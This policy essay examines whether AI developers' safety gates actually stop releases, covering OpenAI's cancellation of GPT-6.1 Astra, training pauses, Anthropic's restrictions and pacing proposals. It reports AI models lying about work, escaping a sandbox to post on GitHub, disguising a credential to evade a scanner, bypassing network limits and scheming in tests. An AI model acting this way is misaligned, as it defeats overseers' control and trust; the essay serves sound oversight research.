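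Cancelling GPT-6.1 was also unusually easy for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a very new model. Launching GPT-6.1 would have been awkward, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization, and its president was due at a White House event for AI executives the day after the cancellation. OpenAI had also temporarily stopped training its most capable models, so its engineers probably could not have started fixing GPT-6.1 immediately.

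The faults were also bad for business. A company that pays for an accounting agent does not want one that lies about what it has done. GPT-6.1 might therefore have failed a purely commercial review too, although safety researchers found the problem.

The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that falls on outsiders. Most customers will be happy with a model that is honest and obedient but can help a terrorist, and the company will lose more by holding it back. GPT-6.1 shows that a safety gate can stop a release when the company loses little by stopping it and the faults also affect paying users. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had stopped a release when it had no recent model to sell and customers would never have noticed the danger.

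In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected to a private company making it.

### Two delayed models

OpenAI has delayed models over safety since well before it had a safety framework. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months after announcing it, fearing that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news.

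The more recent example is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Sam Altman first postponed its release in June 2025 because researchers had made an unexpected advance, not for safety reasons. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. He pointed out that a company cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it.

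OpenAI used the delay of about three weeks to train versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as a determined attacker might. It concluded that even these did not reach the High level of its framework, and released the model on 5 August. The safety review therefore delayed the release and produced evidence about the model's risks, but did not lead to a fix. OpenAI may also have had a second motive for the delay. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, and a few more weeks would have helped OpenAI compete with it.

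OpenAI decided to slow development of GPT-6 Astra because of a written rule. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

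OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities.

OpenAI had by then confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the tests had made the danger look more certain. The company released the model because it trusted its new safeguards. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra stayed within its authorised tasks more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. This outcome fits both the weak form and a live gate. Since OpenAI had not announced a launch date, the length of the delay cannot be determined.

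### Stops during training and staff use

OpenAI also stopped work on models at least three times in 2026 before they reached a release gate. Each time, something had already gone wrong or looked likely to.

The first case was a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company let some staff use it. During one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and published the results on the public website GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

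OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model. Engineers turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When they replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Staff regained limited access several weeks before the company published its account in July.

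OpenAI's tests before staff use had missed these failures, and monitoring caught them only after staff began using the model. This is evidence that OpenAI was cautious, but not that its gate worked. Withdrawing the model also could not undo all the effects of its use. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it.

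On 18 August, OpenAI announced the second stop, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the company had committed in its framework to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

The dates suggest that the framework was not the only cause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by about 4 August. But OpenAI only concluded on 6 August that Astra might be Critical. The Hugging Face break-in in July is a more likely reason for the early start, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

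After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

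The third stop, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the incident in which an agent got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used the time to investigate and to add two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that the company also had its strongest models attack its containment, and that they found new ways to escape from virtual machines and reach the internet.

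Unexpected events prompted at least two of these stops, and probably all three. There is no public example of OpenAI refusing to continue after a scheduled review held before training or staff use.

Anthropic responded differently that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Both companies limited some models to selected partners, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

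### Restrictions and added safeguards

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April 2026 the company instead offered it to a restricted group of organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

The decision to restrict the release of Mythos Preview did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the model's system card. A formal review under that policy could therefore have approved a general release. Executives restricted the release based on their judgement about a danger that the policy's thresholds did not cover.

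This case can support either side. It suggests that Anthropic's leaders could still choose freely shortly before launch and were willing to give up sales, but also that the written gate covered the wrong dangers. Restricting access also had a commercial advantage, because a large model uses a lot of computing power and developers were short of it. By June, Anthropic offered a widely available model called Fable and a version of Mythos for trusted users.

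The framework did change the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic launched the model on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 filters and security measures. It had ruled out the need for these in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter standard as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

Nothing suggests the launch was late. Anthropic had been building the filters for months, and the decision took effect on launch day. A gate can work this smoothly only if staff foresee the danger and prepare for it. The repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 after outside testing belong in the same group, but they were last-minute fixes to particular weaknesses.

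### Releases that went ahead regardless

Most releases go ahead as planned, perhaps because the models passed their tests, so cases in which a company skipped or rushed a review are more informative.

The clearest case of a skipped review comes from late 2022, when OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review major releases. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied the report, then confirmed that it had run small tests the board had not reviewed beforehand.

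The board never got the chance to decide, because the people running the test did not ask for its approval. There is no public evidence that the test harmed anyone, and it took place before any developer had a modern safety framework. The episode still shows that a gate needs some way to stop staff from going around it, such as a technical lock on the model.

The reported rush before GPT-4o also belongs in this group, although OpenAI denied cutting corners. GPT-4.1 is harder to classify. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying the model was "not a frontier model" and would therefore have no system card of its own. OpenAI may still have tested it thoroughly, but as in the Deep Think dispute, the developer decided how to classify its own model.

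### When a government stops a release

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos, which were already on the market. Both returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Lawfare reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These cases should not count as successes for the companies' own gates, since neither company had decided on its own to hold the model back. Still, Anthropic had customers for both models, and presumably contracts with some of them, yet it was able to withdraw the models when the law required it to. This suggests that commitments that seem to make stopping impossible may only make it harder.

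European regulation has also delayed or prevented many launches in the EU and UK. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. The report found 68 such cases in total and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.

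Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. So a company can move a launch date, at least in one region, when its lawyers see a serious enough risk. A company that holds back a product from the whole EU over privacy law would find it hard to argue that it can't delay a launch for safety.

### One cancellation out of how many?

To judge how often gates stop a release, we need to know how many releases they could have stopped. GovAI's figure of 375 is a good starting point, but it has three problems.

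The dataset records whether releases reached Europe late. It excludes models that companies cancelled everywhere, and it counts a model delayed by a month everywhere as on time. It therefore gives a rough count of launches but cannot show how often safety gates stopped or delayed one.

The count also goes back to 2018, five years before Anthropic published the first modern safety framework, and includes many models that nobody considered especially dangerous. It ends in May 2026, four months before OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1. Adding GPT-6.1 gives a rate of one cancellation in 376, or about 0.3%. The true rate would be even lower, because companies have launched more models since May.

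A much narrower count includes only launches for which a company or tester has published an outside testing window. The earlier table of testing windows covers 11 such launches between February 2025 and November 2026. With GPT-6.1 added, the rate is one in 12, or about 8%. This count is too narrow because it misses every model without published testing dates.

To calculate how often safety gates stop or change releases, the fairest denominator would be the number of new flagship models since late 2023, when safety frameworks began to spread. Nobody has published an agreed list of these models, and people would disagree about which to include.

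### What a single stop is worth

Even without an exact count, we can work out how much a cancellation should change our minds. Suppose, using invented rates, that a live gate stops 1 release in 20. An empty gate, which companies treat as a formality, might still appear to stop 1 in 200, because a company will occasionally drop a model for commercial reasons and cite safety.

If there have been 30 releases and no stops, the calculation goes as follows:

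- With live gates, the chance of no stops is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21%.
- With empty gates, it is 0.995 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 86%.

A record with no stops is therefore about four times as likely if the gates are empty as if they are live. Someone who initially considered empty and live gates equally likely should now put the chance of live gates at 20%.

If exactly one of the 30 releases was stopped, the chance of that record is about 34% with live gates and 13% with empty ones. This favours live gates by about 2.6 to 1, so someone who started at even odds should put the chance of live gates at 72%. One cancellation instead of none changes the odds by a factor of more than ten, so the result depends heavily on whether GPT-6.1 counts as a stop or as a delay before GPT-6.2.

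The number of releases matters as well:

| Releases | No stops | One stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 to 1 for empty gates | 6 to 1 for live gates |
| 30 | 4 to 1 for empty gates | 2.6 to 1 for live gates |
| 50 | 10 to 1 for empty gates | About even |
| 100 | About 100 to 1 for empty gates | About 10 to 1 for empty gates |

A rejection rate of 1 in 20 only makes sense for models that are a real step up in ability, because nobody expects a good gate to reject that many minor updates. Applying the rate to all 375 releases would wrongly make it look almost impossible that the gates are live.

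The calculation also treats the 30 releases as separate pieces of evidence about one kind of gate. OpenAI's gate may be able to stop or change a release while another company's is a formality. GPT-6.1 is evidence about OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, but much weaker evidence about Google, or even about OpenAI two years earlier.

### What the public record misses

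Companies do not have to announce when they reject a model. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, but the public only learned this later. If half of all stops stay secret, the live gates in the example would produce a visible stop in only 1 release in 40, and the empty ones in 1 in 400. A record of 30 releases with no visible stops would then favour empty gates by only about 2 to 1, instead of 4 to 1.

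Companies build some models without ever planning to sell them, so Anthropic's internal Model 2 and the research model in the Hugging Face break-in count as cancellations only if there is evidence that the companies once meant to sell them.

Problems that staff fix before the final gate also leave little evidence. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version internally or externally. Anthropic concluded that later training had largely fixed the problem, and the finished model launched with no publicly visible delay.

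Other errors make gates look more effective than they are. A company gains more from saying it held back a model for safety than from admitting the model was late, too expensive or disappointing. This incentive was especially strong for OpenAI in September 2026, when it was calling for an industry slowdown and preparing to go public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 after the Journal had reported it, but that Jain had already given the newspaper an interview. The company was therefore evidently willing to have the story told.

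Outsiders can partly correct for this by looking at what the developer gave up and whether its explanation was specific. OpenAI gave up a launch that was at most weeks away and named two faults that made its own model look bad, which is more convincing than a general statement about taking extra care. Publishing GPT-6.1's test scores with their dates would be more convincing still, because outsiders could then check whether the bad results came before the decision.

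## Would earlier or more binding gates work better?

An earlier safety gate makes stopping easier but gives reviewers less information. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this trade-off in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

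Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that some of their choices would be wrong, and to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. An AI developer following his advice would worry less about when a review takes place and more about how difficult and expensive it would be to comply with the outcome.

### What a developer knows before training

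Developers can forecast some things about a model very well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company used small models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast the finished model's average error at predicting text. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The size of a training run is also a poor predictor of whether the model will be honest. A forecast of GPT-6.1 Astra's honesty based on its predecessor's would have been wrong.

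A review before training can still check the developer's precautions. Reviewers can ask whether the sandbox can contain the strongest existing model, who watches the alerts at night and who has the authority to halt the run. They could have asked these questions before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, without knowing exactly how capable those models were.

Rejecting a model before training is riskier than rejecting it before release, because the decision rests on a forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 planned models would be dangerous to release. A review before training identifies five of them but also rejects 18 safe models. A review before release identifies nine and wrongly flags only six, but by then companies have committed so much that they act on only a third of the warnings, stopping three dangerous models and two safe ones.

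The early review stops two more dangerous models than the late review, but also 16 more safe ones. It is the better gate only if releasing a dangerous model is more than eight times as bad as losing a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help start an epidemic. But if companies always obeyed the late review, it would do better than the early review on both counts, stopping nine dangerous models and six safe ones. For dangers that begin at release, making the late gate binding may therefore do more good than moving it earlier.

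### Norway and the Netherlands moved their reviews

Since 2000, outside consultants have checked the cost and planning of Norway's largest state projects before parliament pays for them. By that point the government had usually settled on a particular solution, such as a bridge instead of a better ferry. In 2005 the finance ministry therefore added a review of the basic concept, before detailed planning begins. Ministries must compare at least two different concepts with the option of doing nothing.

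The results on cost look good. Samset and Volden (2013), in *Investing for Impact*, reported that about 80% of the first 40 projects finished within the budget parliament had approved. Parliament sets that budget at a level expected to suffice about 85% of the time, so the consultants' estimates were roughly right. But those 40 projects went through only the later review, so the figure isn't evidence that the earlier one works. Welde and Odeck (2017), in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, found that cost estimates for Norwegian roads rose mostly before the formal approval, much as they did for the Dutch railways.

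The concept review has contributed to some cancellations. Norwegian sports leaders dropped a bid to hold the 2018 Winter Olympics in Tromsø after an outside review raised doubts about its cost. However, the cabinet can ignore the reviewers. Reviewers found that a planned ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula would cost more than it was worth, and parliament later budgeted money for it anyway. The early review let politicians refuse the tunnel before much money had been spent on it, but they had no reason to refuse if they wanted it for their own purposes.

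The Dutch reform began with a commission led by the businessman Peter Elverding, which reported in 2008 that the government took too long to decide on roads and railways. The procedure that followed became law in 2012. Under it, ministers formally open an exploration, compare several solutions with the public's help, and only then name the one they prefer. The Betuweroute planners had chosen a railway first and then studied how to build it.

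This postpones commitment to a particular solution, although the main aim was speed. The government may still commit early to building something, because ministers normally need most of the money in sight before they open the exploration. There is little evidence on whether the government now drops more projects.

### Building a reactor before proving it safe

American nuclear regulators have tried both early and late approval. For decades a company needed a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission gave the Power Reactor Development Company a permit to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's advisory committee had warned that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there, and trade unions sued over the permit.

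The Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the commission could wait to make its full safety finding until the plant was ready to operate. He did not think money already spent would sway the regulators. The company was building at its own risk and knew it might lose everything.

Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, did not believe this. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, momentum would be "on the side of the applicant, not on the side of the public". He thought the regulator would feel that momentum too, because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

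Later events gave Douglas some support. No licensing board refused an operating licence to a finished or nearly finished plant until January 1984, when one turned down the Byron plant in Illinois over poor quality control. An appeal board sent the case back, and Byron had a licence by the end of the year.

But counting only refusals understates the effect of late reviews. In the same month, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio gave up on running it as a nuclear plant when it was about 97% complete. The regulator had not formally refused a licence, but it had halted much of the construction over quality problems, and fixing them had become too expensive.

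Fermi 1 had a partial meltdown in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked coolant flow. Nobody was hurt. The builders had added the plate late in the project as an extra safety measure, so even the strictest reviewers in 1956 could not have examined it.

US nuclear regulators created a combined licence in 1989, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. It lets a company get permission to build and operate a plant before construction starts. The regulator approves the design and specifies the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Most of the argument about safety therefore happens before the company has paid for construction, but the regulator also checks the plant at the end.

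The new system has not made nuclear projects predictable. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 and began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, so an early licence does not oblige its holder to finish.

AI regulators could copy the written tests but not the early approval of a design, because much of what matters about a model emerges during training. Before training, a developer and its reviewers could agree on which results would block a release and what safeguards each result would require. In the experiments on failing products, a stopping rule that someone else had set in advance worked better than one the managers set themselves.

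### OpenAI's review of training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 would apply the idea months earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues.

The document would cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes it, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. Then a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

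Giving each reviewer a veto makes a stop much more likely than requiring a majority vote. If each of three reviewers independently had a 20% chance of objecting to a bad run, the veto rule would stop it 49% of the time, and the majority rule only 10%. In practice, reviewers share an employer and mostly the same evidence, so the gain would be smaller.

The dissent report and the vetoes address biased judgement. OpenAI also wants to make the senior leader of a run accountable for the run's safety case in performance reviews, which would change that leader's incentives a little. None of these measures changes what the company as a whole gains from going ahead, and all three people with a veto work for the company.

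Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. This would help when nobody is watching, but it probably would not have helped in September, when an agent questioned an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate within minutes, but the work kept running. An automatic pause that lasted until someone had finished investigating would have stopped it.

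Three days after OpenAI published the guidelines, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that one of the dismissed researchers, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. They argue that the freedom to disagree and to consult outside experts is a safety mechanism. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, but a dissent report is of little use if its author is afraid of annoying its readers.

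### Shared thresholds and British advice

OpenAI has also asked for rules that bind its competitors. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

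OpenAI's article sets out two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, quotes both in his commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, and thinks they amount to having no limits. He has a point, because if the limits can change and the safeguards need only be "sufficient", nearly everything depends on who interprets them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants AI labs to agree on the limits.

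The measure OpenAI proposes is more promising than the wording. Downes notes that the article refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, which OpenAI forecast accurately for GPT-4. A perplexity limit could therefore apply before a training run starts. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the limit would need to be combined with other tests.

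The UK's AI Security Institute also wants to act earlier. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. The institute's priority is to work with developers on technical practices and controls that could later inform formal standards, and it does not seek to mandate anything.

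*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Good advice is much more useful to a developer that does not know how to contain a model than to one that knows how but finds it too expensive.

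### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed the most binding scheme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.

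The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but expects "many huge problems" with it. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

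The waiting period depends less on that science because nobody would have to prove a model dangerous to make the company wait. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, from outpacing human understanding. Someone would still have to decide which models counted as significantly more capable.

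Sixty to 90 days is about 43 to 64 working days, at least twice the testing time that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate. But outside testers would benefit only if they had access during the wait. The rule also would not postpone a public launch, so it would not prevent a company from selling a model to customers on the day it finished training.

Lifland's group estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the assumption about small improvements is generous.

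Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach an extreme level of ability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland is less critical, and estimates that 14 days would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks and give the company useful practice.

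Anthropic also postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says the delay was to improve Anthropic's security. This is a rare public case of a developer delaying a training run before it starts. Since February, Anthropic's policy has set no fixed condition for starting one. Lifland's model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

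The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | When it acts | Who decides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | Senior research and safety staff, each with a veto | Only within OpenAI, which can change them |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Before a developer passes each level of ability | Not settled | Only if developers or governments agree to them |
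| AI Security Institute's best practice | During development | The developer | No |
| Amodei's risk assessments | At the start of training and of internal use | The developer, though the government could block the work | Only if Congress passes a law |
| Amodei's waiting period | After training, before the model helps with AI research | The law sets a minimum and an agency can extend it | Only if Congress passes a law, apart from Anthropic's 14 days |

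### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large AI companies want rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic faces this accusation when it argues for regulation.

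One reply to the worry about small companies is that the rules would cover only companies at the frontier. Lehane, arguing for OpenAI's similar proposals, wants them to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. That addresses the worry for now, but a start-up that later caught up would face a barrier that today's leaders never did.

Amodei's position on other laws is stronger evidence against the charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

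Capture can also mean that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates, which is what Westover (2026) fears in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work might then continue with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also favour some companies over others.

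A government assessor might resist pressure from developers better than a private one that depends on them for business. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's policy blueprint, suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. But officials have their own loyalties, and a company the administration dislikes would have reason to worry about them.

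Westover also argues that a gate on dangerous deployments acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could steal a dangerous model before anyone tried to release it. A gate that blocks models after bad test results may even discourage companies from running those tests. Amodei's plan avoids some of these problems by covering training and making outside tests compulsory.

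Another worry is that binding gates would hold American companies back while Chinese ones caught up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and could steal American methods. Westover puts the US lead at several months. That lead would cover a 90-day wait, but not the many years of slower progress that Lifland thinks safety requires, so his group wants an international agreement.

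Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says nobody has worked out what pacing AI means in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if better ones are not ready. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a mechanism that requires no safety judgement. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an auditor would verify the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by a year. An auditor can check how computing power is used more easily than judge a safety case. But a company could stay under the cap and still release a dangerous model, so the cap could not replace a release gate.

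### Cheaper changes to the gates that exist

Developers could make their current gates easier to obey without waiting for a law, for example by not setting a public launch date until testing ends. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

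A private deadline can cause this pressure as easily as a public one, so banning early announcements would not be enough. A company could instead tie the launch date to the end of testing, for example by promising not to launch a model until 15 working days after testers deliver their final report. If testing ran late, the launch would be delayed too, and engineers would still have the same amount of time for repairs. By comparison, SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the release.

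This measure would burden a company that releases a model every few months. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blames the culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, managers under pressure would find ways to declare testing finished early, unless the testers made that decision.

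Contracts that allow for a delay would be cheaper still. A clause could let the developer supply an older model, without penalty, if the new one fails a safety review. In the earlier invented example, commitments to customers and the money already spent raised the company's acceptable risk from 6% to 12.8%. If the clause removed the whole loss from not releasing, the acceptable risk would fall to 9.8%. Customers might want a discount in return, but many care more about uninterrupted service than about having the newest version.

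The clause works only if the developer has something else to supply. Keeping a good older model on sale uses computing power that companies are short of, but it makes it much easier to refuse a release. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra partly because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. An older model is less useful as a fallback when it has the same flaw, or when it is less capable than what the company has promised investors.

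Having someone outside the product line make the decision would help most with bias, but another executive would still answer for the company's revenue. A board committee is somewhat further from the launch, and a public agency is further still. Of the three, only the agency would have the job of weighing harm to people outside the company, though it would need staff who understand the tests and the legal power to see them.

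Liability could serve some of the same purpose as a gate by making the company pay for more of the harm it causes. The Institute for Security and Technology calls it the backstop that gives other duties consequences, and criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving it as a single principle. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own.

These measures mostly concern the release gate, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Preventing that would have required better isolation before the test began. The measures would matter more for the invented company that promised its model to a customer on 3 March. A review that day could not have examined the model, because it did not yet exist. A contract clause allowing for a failed safety test would have left the September reviewers much freer to say no.
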